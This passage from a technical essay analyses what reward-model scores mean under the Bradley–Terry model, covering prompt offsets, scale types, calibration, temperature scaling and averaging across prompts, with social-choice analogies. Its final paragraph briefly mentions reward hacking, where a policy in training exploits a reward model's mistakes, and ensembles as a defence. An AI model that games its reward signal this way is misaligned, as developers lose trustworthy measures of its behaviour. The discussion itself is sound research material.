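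The theorem requires every starting state to have the same credit, so all totals shift by a single constant. This is because the labeller can compare trajectories with different starting states, and unequal credits would change those choices. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, and annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Credits can therefore differ between prompts, and they act as prompt offsets.

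Skalse and colleagues also consider a labeller who chooses between gambles over trajectories and always takes the one with the higher expected reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive number wouldn't change these choices, so they leave its scale undetermined. Noisy choices do fix the scale, because how often the labeller picks the worse trajectory depends on the size of the gap in reward, but only if the noise follows the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues also judge ambiguity by its effect on the task. It does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. For example, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change which response best-of-N selection picks.

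### A unique scale and a finite estimate

When the comparison graph is connected, exact choice probabilities would determine the scores up to a constant, but a limited number of choices may not give a usable estimate. If ten annotators compare two responses and all prefer the first, the responses are connected, but the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite.

L. R. Ford gave the condition for a finite estimate in 1957. It is often called the Zermelo–Ford condition, since Ernst Zermelo had introduced the model in 1929. However we divide the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten some item in the other. Wu and colleagues point out two ways to violate this condition. The first is that nobody has compared items across the groups, so their relative position is undetermined, and more judgements of the existing pairs won't help. The second is that people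 have compared them, but one group has never won. More judgements of the same pairs can solve that problem. For example, if ten annotators all prefer one response to another, the estimated gap is infinite, but an eleventh who prefers the losing response would reduce it to log(10/1), or about 2.3.

### Difference scale or ordinal scale

Suppes and Zinnes give six ways to write the Bradley–Terry model, each with its own uniqueness theorem. One gives a difference scale for scores, and another gives a ratio scale for strengths. If the formula raises the strengths to an unspecified power, the strengths may be multiplied by any positive constant and raised to any positive power, which makes a log-interval scale. If the formula adds an unspecified constant to each strength, the strengths form an interval scale. Suppes and Zinnes accept all of these as correct representations of the same choices.

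Applying any increasing function to the scores leaves the predictions unchanged if the formula undoes that function before subtracting. For example, cubing P's scores of 2, 1 and −1 gives 8, 1 and −1, and a formula that takes cube roots first still predicts 73%, 88% and 95%. But the relative size of the gaps changes. The first gap is half the second in the original scores and 3.5 times the second in the cubed scores, where the gaps are 7 and 2.

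Some researchers conclude that the scale is only ordinal. Their argument concerns the Rasch model of educational testing, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a test-taker's ability as one score and a question's difficulty as the other. Adding a constant to all the scores preserves the fit, which suggests that the unit is fixed and the zero is arbitrary. But after taking exponentials, the unit seems arbitrary and the zero fixed. These researchers resolve the paradox by allowing every change that preserves the fit. We can stretch and squeeze the ability axis as we like without changing any test-taker's chance of answering each question correctly, so only the order of abilities is fixed.

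Suppes and Zinnes's definition blocks this argument because it holds the formula fixed while the numbers vary. Without that restriction, the same argument would apply to length. They observe that we can represent laying rods end to end by multiplying numbers instead of adding them, and the admissible transformations then raise the numbers to a power instead of multiplying them by a constant. If every change of numbers and rule together were admissible, length would have only an ordinal scale, which few people would accept.

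The ordinal argument is still right that the choices alone give no reason to prefer subtraction over a formula with cube roots. A gap of 1.0 means that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and that percentage stays the same if the scores are transformed and the formula is changed to match. The choices don't support the further claim that equal gaps are equal improvements in quality. A reward model's loss function contains the logistic formula, so the model's scores are on a difference scale relative to that formula, provided that the formula describes how annotators choose.

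### What training adds

All these derivations assume the probabilities are known. In practice, most pairs receive a single judgement, so the observed frequency is 0% or 100%. Each such pair, taken alone, fails the Zermelo–Ford condition, and its best-fitting score gap is infinite.

Even when each pair is judged only once, a neural network can learn choice frequencies to some extent, because it uses the same weights for all pairs. If annotators prefer the more detailed response in 73% of similar pairs, and the network can't tell these pairs apart, its loss is lowest when it scores the more detailed response 1.0 higher. How well the score gaps of real reward models predict choice frequencies has to be tested by experiment.

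A flexible network may learn to rank every training pair correctly. Doubling all its scores then lowers the loss on every pair, so the unit of the scores depends on how long training lasts and on any penalty for large scores or weights. Fang and colleagues list such penalties (regularisation) and Bayesian priors among the ways to ensure a finite solution.

A penalty can greatly affect the fitted gap between two reward scores. If the data contain one judgement of one pair, and 0.05 times the squared gap is added to the loss, the best-fitting gap is 1.6, which corresponds to an 84% chance of the observed choice. With the same judgement but 0.005 in place of 0.05, the gap is 3.4 and the chance is 97%.

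Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset. Each model was a single linear layer on top of the frozen internal states of the same language model, and they evaluated all four on the same test set.

| Training data | Learned margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 78.4% |
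| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The margin is the gap between two responses' scores. The SHP model had the smallest margin but ranked test pairs more accurately than two of the others, so a wider margin is not a reliable sign of a better reward model. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the weaker results of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to their emphasis on safety, which poorly matches the general-purpose test set. The margins don't show whether the people behind one dataset agreed more or whether its pairs were easier to fit.

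Prompt offsets, by contrast, can be left over from initialization, because the loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. The loss therefore gives no gradient to a constant that the last layer adds to every score. In a linear reward model, it also gives none to the weight on any feature that both responses to a prompt always share, such as the prompt's topic, so this weight keeps its initial value unless a penalty shrinks it.

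Other offsets are side effects of what the model learns within prompts. Suppose longer responses tend to win, and the model learns to add 0.5 to the score for every hundred words. Answers to a prompt that calls for 800 words will then score around 4.0, and answers to one that calls for 100 words will score around 0.5, even though no annotator has compared responses across the two prompts.

The model's architecture can be treated as an assumption about preferences, but justifying such offsets this way requires evidence beyond comparisons within prompts. If the value of a response were a weighted sum of certain features, with the same weights for every prompt, comparisons within prompts could determine the weights. They could then also determine how much responses to different prompts differ, apart from features that the responses to a prompt always share. But these comparisons can't show that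 the same weights apply across prompts. The justification is even weaker for a large network that can represent r + c(x) about as easily as r. Its architecture excludes very few offsets, and the network's initial weights and the training algorithm select one set from the many that fit.

### Choices that no scores fit

Sometimes no scores fit the comparisons. If one response beats a second in 73% of comparisons, and the second beats a third in 73%, the Bradley–Terry formula requires the first to beat the third in 88%. Xing states that, in general, the log-odds must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Circular preferences violate this condition, and so do milder inconsistencies.

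Training produces scores even when choices don't obey the formula. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted probabilities, with more weight on pairs that occur more often. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer collected. Pukdee and colleagues also trained models on 131,072 simulated comparisons that obey the formula and, separately, on the same number altered so that they don't. Both kinds of model approached the same scores, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first kind and 6.6 for the second. The larger error therefore couldn't be detected from the scores alone.

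Such a fit can even get the order wrong. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three responses, B is second and C is last. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, perhaps because its strengths are hard to see, and B beats C in 88%. The majority therefore prefers the better response in every pair. But when each pair occurs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the sum of their win rates. That sum is 128% for B and 120% for A, so the fit ranks B first.

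Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The part of the log-odds that no scores can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where scores did exist. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008), but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.06) when ties count as half a win for each side. The misfit is also small in practical terms, reducing predictive information by 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes combine many prompts and annotators, which could produce the inconsistency even if each annotator's choices on each prompt fitted a score.

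## Gaps and ratios between scores

Developers usually compare reward scores by subtracting one from another or dividing one by another. The table covers five such comparisons, using the scores for prompts P (2.0, 1.0 and −1.0) and Q (5.0, 4.5 and 4.0). "Yes" means the claim is meaningful under that class of transformations.

| Claim | SHIFT | COMMON UNIT | SEPARATE UNITS | ORDER ONLY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
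| 1. P's second response scores 2.0 above its third | yes | no | no | no |
| 2. P's first-to-second gap is half its second-to-third gap | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3. The first-to-second gap is larger for P than for Q | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4. P's first response is twice as good as its second | no | no | no | no |
| 5. The odds that people choose P's first response over its second are e to 1 | yes | no | no | no |

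Each class contains the one to its left. For example, r + c(x) is a·r + c(x) with a = 1. A proof for one class therefore also holds for every class to its left, and a counterexample in one class is also a counterexample for every class to its right.

### Gaps on one prompt

The first claim is meaningful under SHIFT because both scores contain the same prompt offset, which cancels when we subtract. If the gap is 2.0, the odds that an annotator chooses the higher-scoring response are exp(2.0), or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. The claim is not meaningful under COMMON UNIT, because doubling all the scores changes the gap to 4.0 even though annotators still choose the same response 88% of the time. A developer who doubts the unit can therefore report a percentage counted from annotators' choices, but not the gap of 2.0.

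The second claim compares two gaps, 1.0 and 2.0. Replacing r with a(x)·r + c(x) multiplies both gaps by a(x), and the offset c(x) cancels, so the first gap is still half the second. A nonlinear increasing function can change this ratio. For example, exponentiating P's scores gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. The order is the same, but the gaps are now 4.67 and 2.35, so the first gap is now the larger one.

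Under ORDER ONLY, we can still say that the gap from the first response to the third is larger than the gap from the first to the second, but this only restates that the third response ranks below the second.

### Gaps on different prompts

P's first response scores 1.0 higher than its second, and Q's first scores 0.5 higher than its second. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number keeps P's gap larger. If Q has its own unit, we may multiply its scores by 4 and leave P's unchanged. Q's gap is then 2.0, which makes the third claim false.

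According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating uncertainty in reward models, some researchers treat a small gap as a sign of uncertainty about which response people prefer. A developer who sends the pairs with the smallest gaps to annotators is comparing gaps across prompts. This is reasonable if she wants the pairs on which annotators will split most evenly and the gaps predict choices well. If she wants the pairs whose responses differ least in quality, she must also assume that annotators are equally consistent on all prompts.

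A reward gap can be a poor guide to quality when annotators want different things. Suppose 73% of people find y1 slightly better than y2 and gain 1 point of benefit each from it, while the other 27% can't use y1 and lose 10 points each. A Bradley–Terry fit gives y1 a reward 1.0 higher than y2, but the average person is about 2 points worse off with y1. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ranking by win rates is not the same as ranking by expected utility when preferences depend on a context the learner can't observe. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks by win rates when pairs are drawn uniformly.

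### Ratios of scores and ratios of odds

P's first response scores 2.0 and its second 1.0. Adding 1 to all of P's scores gives 3.0 and 2.0, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. An offset can produce any ratio k except 1, since adding c = (2 − k)/(k − 1) to both scores makes the first k times the second. For example, subtracting 1.5 gives 0.5 and −0.5, a ratio of −1. The claim fails under SHIFT, the narrowest of the four classes, so no assumption about annotator noise can make it meaningful. "100% better" and percentage changes in mean reward fail for the same reason.

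The fifth claim is a ratio claim that does survive. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that people choose y1 over y2 are

exp(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) = exp(r(x, y1)) / exp(r(x, y2))

Here exp(r) is the strength from Suppes and Zinnes's version of the model, which is on a ratio scale within a prompt. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies every strength by exp(c(x)), so the ratio between two responses' strengths doesn't change. P's three strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. After we add 1 to the scores, they are 20.09, 7.39 and 1.00, and the first is still e (about 2.72) times the second. The odds that the first response is preferred to the third are about 20 to 1, and the odds for the second are about 7.4 to 1, so they also differ by a factor of e.

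The Plackett–Luce model generalizes Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two responses. The probability that a response comes first is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. For P's three responses, this gives 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Only the ratios between strengths affect these probabilities, so researchers often fix the free factor by making the strengths sum to 1, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) does.

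Under COMMON UNIT, the strengths no longer form a ratio scale, because doubling the scores squares the ratio of strengths. The first claim fails for the same reason, since a score gap of 1.0 is equivalent to odds of e to 1.

If the gap is log 2, or 0.69, we can say that people choose one response twice as often as the other. This describes how often people choose each response, not how much better one is, because people may agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference. If two essays are identical except for one spelling mistake, the correct version might win 95% of comparisons, which is a gap of 2.9, although the essays are almost equally good.

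### Elo ratings

Chess players know a difference scale of this kind as the Elo rating. In its common logistic form, the expected score of a player rated R1 against one rated R2 is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R1 − R2)/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives about 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a smaller unit, so a reward gap of 1.0 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

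Ratings of 2000 and 1000 do not show that one player is twice as good as the other, because adding 1000 points to every rating would make them 3000 and 2000 without changing any prediction. If two clubs' members never play outsiders, the clubs' ratings also have unrelated zeros. A player rated 1800 in one club could be much stronger than a player rated 1800 in the other, although a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 64% in both. Similarly, if reward scores share one fixed unit across prompts, gaps between scores can be compared across prompts, but the scores themselves cannot.

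### Gaps from different reward models

If the Bradley–Terry formula held and training recovered the exact probabilities, two reward models trained on the same choices would have the same gaps between scores. In practice, the length of training and any penalties affect the unit of the scores, and some reward models use a different training objective.

The differences can be very large. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models on WinoGender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations whose versions differ only in the gender of a pronoun. For each occupation, they subtracted the male version's score from the female version's, then averaged the absolute values of these gaps. They also counted how often the female version scored higher and converted the count to log-odds, where zero means an even split. The percentages in the last column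 follow from the log-odds.

| Reward model | Average absolute gap | Log-odds, female over male | Female version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 26.975 | 0.601 | 65% |
| Skywork-8B | 1.253 | −1.012 | 27% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 0.293 | −0.134 | 47% |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.072 | 0.423 | 60% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.002 | 0.033 | 51% |

Eurus-RM-7B looks more than 20 times as biased as Skywork-8B when bias is measured by raw gaps, but Skywork-8B is more one-sided when pairs are counted, since it scored the male version at least as high in 73% of them. InternLM2-7B likewise has a smaller average gap than INF-ORM-70B but a clearer preference. Under the logistic formula, a gap of 27 would mean odds of about 500 billion to 1 that people prefer one pronoun to the other. Annotators' preferences aren't that lopsided, so the formula with its usual unit can't describe these scores.

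Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat each model's scale as arbitrary up to a positive affine transformation (a·r + b, with a > 0). They compare models only by accuracy and log-odds, which depend only on the sign of each gap and so would stay meaningful even if only the order of a model's scores were. The drawback is that a model that always prefers the male version by a tiny margin gets the same log-odds as one that always prefers it by a wide margin.

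The paper once describes InternLM2-7B's gaps as small but fairly consistent in direction. By its own rule, a gap of 0.072 can be called small or large only in comparison with other gaps from the same model. A better measure would divide the gender gap by, say, the model's average gap between safe and unsafe answers. Multiplying all the model's scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio, but the ratio still requires the scores to have the same unit across prompts.

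### Whether gaps predict choices

Under SHIFT, the gap between two scores predicts how often people will choose one response over the other. For scores of 3.2 and 1.7, an example from Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the gap of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 82% under the Bradley–Terry formula, and a developer can test that prediction. Some researchers doubt that gaps should be read this way. Roitman calls reward scores ordinal and says that neither number in the example is a probability that the response is correct or helpful. Chen et al. (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, describe these scores as uncalibrated and lacking a probabilistic interpretation. Both are right about single scores, but their objections don't rule out reading the gap as a prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating reward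 models by their calibration, their accuracy on new pairs and their effect on the policy, and not reading raw scores as absolute utilities.

A reward model is calibrated if people choose the predicted response in 73% of the pairs for which it predicts 73%, and likewise for other percentages. Testing this takes only one judgement per pair. In a thousand pairs with a 73% prediction, people should choose the predicted response in about 730.

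The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). We sort the predictions into bins by predicted probability, take the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |f_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total, f_b is the observed frequency and p_b is the average prediction. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions average 73% and come true 65% of the time, while the other 40 average 95% and come true 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 · 0.08 + 0.4 · 0.15, or about 0.11.

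Preference datasets list the chosen response first, so the first response would win every comparison in every bin. To correct for this, *RewardUQ* enters each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite outcomes.

A low ECE can hide errors that cancel. If a reward model predicts 73% for many coding pairs and equally many poetry pairs, and the true frequencies are 63% for coding and 83% for poetry, the combined frequency is 73%. The bin shows no error, yet the gaps are too wide for coding and too narrow for poetry. The ECE also depends on how we choose the bins. Roitman prefers measures based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

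Estimates of uncertainty can also go wrong if they treat each score separately. Suppose three reward models score y1 at 2, 12 and −5, and y2 at 1, 11 and −6. All three have a gap of 1.0 and predict a 73% probability that y1 is preferred. But the scores for each response have a standard deviation of about 8.5. If each response's average score could vary by that much independently, the gap could range from −16 to 18, and the probability from almost 0% to almost 100%. Nearly all this apparent uncertainty comes from offsets that shift both scores equally and so don't affect the prediction. *RewardUQ* trains a group of reward models with a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which discourages such offsets by pulling the scores towards opposite sides of zero.

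### A calibration test on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues tested the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where most prompts have four responses, one of them correct. They evaluated all the leaderboard's reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry method. They excluded two models trained by quantile regression because their outputs can't serve as scores in the Plackett–Luce formula. They also excluded the benchmark's "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that each of the four responses is best. They pooled these probabilities, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and computed the expected calibration error (ECE).

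Reward models with better calibration also tended to have higher accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and for a category that tests whether responses stay on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, while a small mistake in mathematics or in following precise instructions can make an answer completely wrong.

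The test provides limited evidence about human choices because its labels mark which answer is correct, not how many people prefer it. A model could predict choice frequencies perfectly and still do badly. For example, if 70% of people prefer the correct answer to a certain kind of question, a model that predicts 70% will look underconfident, because the correct answer always counts as the winner. A reward model can also be well calibrated without distinguishing good responses from bad ones. If it gave all four responses equal scores, it would predict 25% for each, and its ECE would be zero because exactly one response in four is correct.

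Another problem is that the formula in the paper's appendix divides each score by the sum of the four scores without exponentiating them first. For P's three scores, this would give "probabilities" of 100%, 50% and −50%, which would change with the prompt offset. The omission is probably a notation error, since the main text exponentiates such scores to obtain Plackett–Luce strengths. If the calculation also omitted the exponential, the reported errors depend on arbitrary offsets.

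Another of their experiments shows a risk of reducing choices to one number per item. On two real datasets, rankings of films and of German political parties, they trained a separate classifier for each pair of items. The classifiers predicted pairwise choices well, but fitting Plackett–Luce strengths to their probabilities produced a poorly calibrated model.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a group of reward functions so that the share that score y1 higher matches the share of annotators who prefer y1. The method uses only the order of each function's scores, not the size of the gaps between them, so it works even under ORDER ONLY.

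### Temperature scaling

If a reward model's gaps are too wide or too narrow overall, temperature scaling can correct them after training. It divides every gap by a number T before applying the logistic function, so 1/T replaces the noise factor β. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on comparisons the reward model hasn't seen. Dividing by T changes the unit of the scores but not their order, so accuracy stays the same.

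The correction can be large. Pukdee and colleagues' reward model trained on HH-RLHF had a learned margin of 10.8, which the logistic formula converts to odds of about 49,000 to 1. Yet the model ordered 26% of test pairs incorrectly. If every test pair had a gap of 10.8, the best T would be about 10.3. Dividing by T would reduce the gap to 1.05, which corresponds to the 74% of pairs the model ordered correctly.

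The same method can give a unit to scores that never had one. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, applied it to a language model judge that rates answers directly, using 480 answers that a stronger model had also rated. The fitted slope, which plays the role of 1/T, was 4.26, so when the judge rates one answer 0.1 higher than another, there is a 60% chance that the stronger model also prefers it. The predictions were not very informative, with a Brier score of 0.223 compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. One reason is that the judge rated 61% of the answers exactly 0.85.

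Sood concludes that such judges are better at comparing answers than at measuring them. On pairs of answers to the same prompt, the judge agreed with the stronger model in 22 of the 26 cases where the judge didn't give a tie. But 18 of those 26 pairs involved a deliberately unhelpful policy, and the judge agreed on all 18. On the other eight it agreed four times, which is no better than chance.

Using a single T assumes that scores have the same unit across prompt types. In the coding and poetry example, coding needs a T above 1 and poetry needs a T below 1, so no single value corrects both. Roitman and Sood warn that one global correction can fail when the relation between scores and outcomes varies with the type of prompt. Fitting a separate T for each type helps, but requires enough comparisons of each. Roitman adds that a correction can become outdated during reinforcement learning, because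 the policy's responses change and the distribution of scores changes with them.

Temperature scaling also keeps the logistic link. If the observed frequencies rise with the gap but don't follow a logistic curve, isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing function, though it needs more data. Platt scaling keeps the logistic curve and adds a constant b inside it. For gaps, b should be zero. Otherwise, the probabilities that y1 beats y2 and that y2 beats y1 wouldn't add up to 1.

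None of these corrections can determine a prompt offset from comparisons within prompts. Dividing r(x, y) + c(x) by T gives r(x, y)/T + c(x)/T, and c(x)/T still cancels from every gap between responses to the same prompt. If T is 2, the lead of Q's worst response over P's best shrinks from 2.0 to 1.0, but the comparisons used to choose T provide no evidence that this lead exists.

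## Averages over prompts, reward models and qualities

Most published claims about reward scores concern averages or sums, not single gaps. A developer may average a policy's scores over a test set, combine several reward models' scores for one response, or add helpfulness and harmlessness scores. These scores can have different zeros and units, so the result may depend on conventions that would cancel in a single gap.

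### Two policies on the same prompts

In the invented example, policy A's responses score 2.0 on prompt P and 4.0 on prompt Q, and policy B's score 1.0 and 4.5. A's mean is 3.0 and B's is 2.75. Let yA and yB be the two policies' responses to prompt x, and let n be the number of prompts. If we add an offset c(x) to all the scores for each prompt, the difference between the means is

(1/n) · Σ [r(x, yA) + c(x)] − (1/n) · Σ [r(x, yB) + c(x)] = (1/n) · Σ [r(x, yA) − r(x, yB)]

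Each offset is added once and subtracted once, so the offsets cancel. "A averages 0.25 more than B" is therefore meaningful under SHIFT. Under COMMON UNIT the difference becomes 0.25·a, so its size is arbitrary, but A still has the higher mean because a is positive.

Even that weaker claim fails under SEPARATE UNITS. If we multiply Q's scores by 4 and leave P's unchanged, A scores 2.0 and 16.0, with a mean of 9.0, while B scores 1.0 and 18.0, with a mean of 9.5.

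A developer who knows roughly how much the units vary can still draw a conclusion. Since A leads by 1.0 on P and trails by 0.5 on Q, it keeps the higher mean as long as Q's scores are multiplied by less than twice the factor for P's. That is a small margin, given that Xing found a factor of six between people judging rotated bars. With many prompts, let S be the sum of A's leads and D the sum of its deficits, with S larger than D. A's mean stays higher whenever the largest a(x) is less than S/D times the smallest. If A trails on no prompt, D is zero and no choice of units can reverse the result.

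The offsets cancel only if each prompt has the same weight in both averages. Suppose a log contains ten of A's responses to Q, one of A's to P, and one of B's to each. A plain average then gives Q's offset more weight for A than for B. Averaging within each prompt first, then over prompts, fixes this.

A higher mean also doesn't imply that people would choose A's responses more often. Suppose A leads by 6.0 on one prompt and trails by 1.0 on each of four others, for a mean lead of 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose A's response nearly always on the first prompt but only 27% of the time on the other four, or 41% of the time overall. The mean lead is an average of log-odds, so one large lead can outweigh several small deficits.

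### Different sets of prompts

Now suppose a developer tests A only on P and B only on Q. The means are 2.0 and 4.5, but adding 3 to P's scores puts A ahead with 5.0. More generally, if A's average gives prompt x a weight of wA(x) and B's gives it wB(x), the offsets change the difference between the means by

Σ [wA(x) − wB(x)] · c(x)

If the weights differ for even one prompt, a suitable offset on that prompt can give this sum any value. Comparing means over different prompt sets therefore fails under SHIFT, and so under all four classes. Examples include "The policy scores higher on coding than on poetry" and a comparison of this month's mean reward with last month's after someone has replaced the test prompts.

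Random samples are a partial exception. If both prompt sets are random samples from the same large collection, they can be used to estimate how A and B would compare on the whole collection, where the offsets cancel. A curve of mean reward during training usually makes this kind of comparison, because each step uses a new random batch. But the average offset differs between batches, which makes the curve go up and down for reasons unrelated to the policy.

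Offsets affect error bars for the same reason. *Poolwise* proves that the share of score variance that lies between prompts can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1, depending on the offsets. Suppose A leads B by an average of 0.25 on 400 prompts, and the lead has a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error is 1.0/√400, or 0.05, so the lead is five standard errors from zero. If the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 5.0, mostly because of offsets, an analyst who treats them as two independent samples gets a standard error of about 0.35 and misses the difference. She should calculate the standard error from the differences on each prompt, which contain no offsets.

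### Percentage improvements

Since 3.0 is 9% more than 2.75, a developer might report that A is 9% better than B. That percentage is the difference between the means divided by B's mean. Shifting Q's scores leaves the difference the same but changes B's mean, so the percentage changes too. If we subtract 3.8 from all of Q's scores, the means become 1.1 and 0.85, and A is now 29% better. If we subtract 6 instead, the means are 0 and −0.25, and the same formula gives −100%, although A's mean is still higher.

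A percentage can survive if its denominator is also a difference of means on the same prompts. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, which compares methods for choosing the pairs that annotators should label, uses such a measure:

relative improvement = 100 · (mean of new method − mean of baseline) / (mean of baseline − mean of random choice)

Offsets cancel within both the numerator and the denominator, and a common unit cancels when we divide. In the table, policy A is the new method, B is the baseline, and random choice picks each of a prompt's three responses equally often.

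| Scores | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of random choice | A's lead as % of B's mean | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.58 | 9% | 150% |
| Q lowered by 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 29% | 150% |
| All scores doubled | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.17 | 9% | 150% |
| Q multiplied by 4 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.33 | −5% | −300% |

The paper's experiment meets the equal-offsets requirement because it used the same eight candidate responses to each prompt for every method and treated their average score as the result of random choice. Each judge's unit cancels, so the percentages from the two reward-model judges can be compared even if one judge's raw gaps are much wider. For both judges, the new method outperformed all five baselines at all three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals include zero.

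The last row of the table shows that the measure still needs a common unit across prompts. It also becomes unstable when the baseline barely beats random choice. A's 150% looks large mainly because B's lead over random choice is only 0.17.

### Prompts in the place of people

Welfare economists have studied the same problem for people instead of prompts. A planner must rank states of society, and each state gives every person some level of utility. Utilitarianism ranks the states by the sum of the utilities, which requires comparing one person's gains with another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed specifying which comparisons are possible by listing the changes to the utility numbers that must not change the ranking. To apply his approach to reward scores, we treat each prompt as a person, each policy as a state of society, and the score of the policy's response to that prompt as the person's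 utility.

*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) describes six such classes of change. Three match ours exactly. In COMMON UNIT each person has a separate zero but all share a unit, in SEPARATE UNITS each person has a separate zero and unit, and in ORDER ONLY each person has a separate increasing function. SHIFT has no counterpart among the six, because all of them allow the unit to change.

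D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, under COMMON UNIT, utilitarianism is the only rule that meets three further conditions. Independence requires that the ranking of two states depend only on the utilities in those two states. The Pareto principle requires that one state rank above another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Anonymity requires that the ranking not depend on which person has which utilities.

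The running example shows why the ranking follows the sum of the scores. Let policy C give P's second response and Q's first, with scores of 1.0 and 5.0. A has 2.0 and 4.0, so A and C have the same total. Subtracting 1.0 from P's scores and 4.0 from Q's leaves A with 1.0 and 0, and C with 0 and 1.0. A and C now have the same two scores with the prompts swapped, so they tie by anonymity. C ranks above B by the Pareto principle, because they tie on P and C scores higher on Q. Therefore A also ranks above B, which matches the order of their totals. The argument changes only the offsets, so it also works under SHIFT.

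A developer who accepts the three conditions must therefore rank policies by their mean scores. The economist Kevin Roberts explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) that dropping anonymity permits weighted sums. A developer might well want to weight prompts by how often users send them.

SEPARATE UNITS allows far fewer rules. When we compare two policies, each prompt supplies only two scores, and changing the prompt's offset and unit can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order. Comparing gaps within a prompt would require a third policy's score, which independence rules out. So under independence, a rule can use only the order of the scores within each prompt, as with ORDER ONLY, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies in both cases. The theorem implies that only a dictatorial rule satisfies both independence and the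 Pareto principle. Here the dictator would be a single prompt, and the policy that scored higher on it would rank higher regardless of the scores on other prompts.

Counting the prompts on which each policy scores higher uses only the order of the scores and treats all prompts alike, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose three policies rank A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts. Dividing each prompt's scores by their spread before averaging avoids the cycle but violates independence, because the spread depends on other responses.

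Some rules, such as maximin, require comparable levels instead of comparable gains. Maximin ranks states by how well off the worst-off person is. The counterpart for policies ranks them by their lowest score on any prompt. A's lowest score is 2.0 and B's is 1.0, both on P, so A does better. Adding 10 to P's scores makes the lowest scores 4.0 for A and 4.5 for B, both on Q, so B does better. A claim about a policy's worst prompt therefore fails even under SHIFT.

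Comparing means over different prompt sets is also analogous to comparing societies with different populations. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, show that such comparisons require more information about utilities than comparisons with a fixed population. Kevin Roberts describes one source of that information, an independent norm that serves as the zero of utility. Adding a person could then count as an improvement if their utility is above the norm.

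Averaging scores over prompts differs from combining people's utilities in several ways. The theorems are about rules that must work for every possible set of utilities. A developer has only one set of scores, and may find that A leads on every prompt, or by enough that no plausible difference in units would change the result. Anonymity has a moral basis when it concerns people, since nobody should count for more because of their name, but there is no moral duty to weight prompts equally. The units also differ, because a utilitarian wants to add up benefits, whereas the unit of a Bradley–Terry score reflects how consistently annotators choose.

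Evidence is also easier to get for comparisons between prompts than between people. Philosophers dispute whether any observation could establish that one person gains more than another, but an annotator can read responses to both P and Q and compare them. Kevin Roberts distinguishes meaningless utility comparisons from meaningful ones for which the information is unavailable, and he argues that some of the missing information can be estimated in the second case. Much of what reward scores lack falls into that second category, because developers have not asked annotators for it.

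### Several reward models on one prompt

A policy in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. One defence is to combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. Each model m has its own prompt offset c_m(x). With M models, these offsets shift the mean score of every response to the prompt by the same amount, (1/M) · Σ c_m(x), so they don't change the responses' ranking by mean score.

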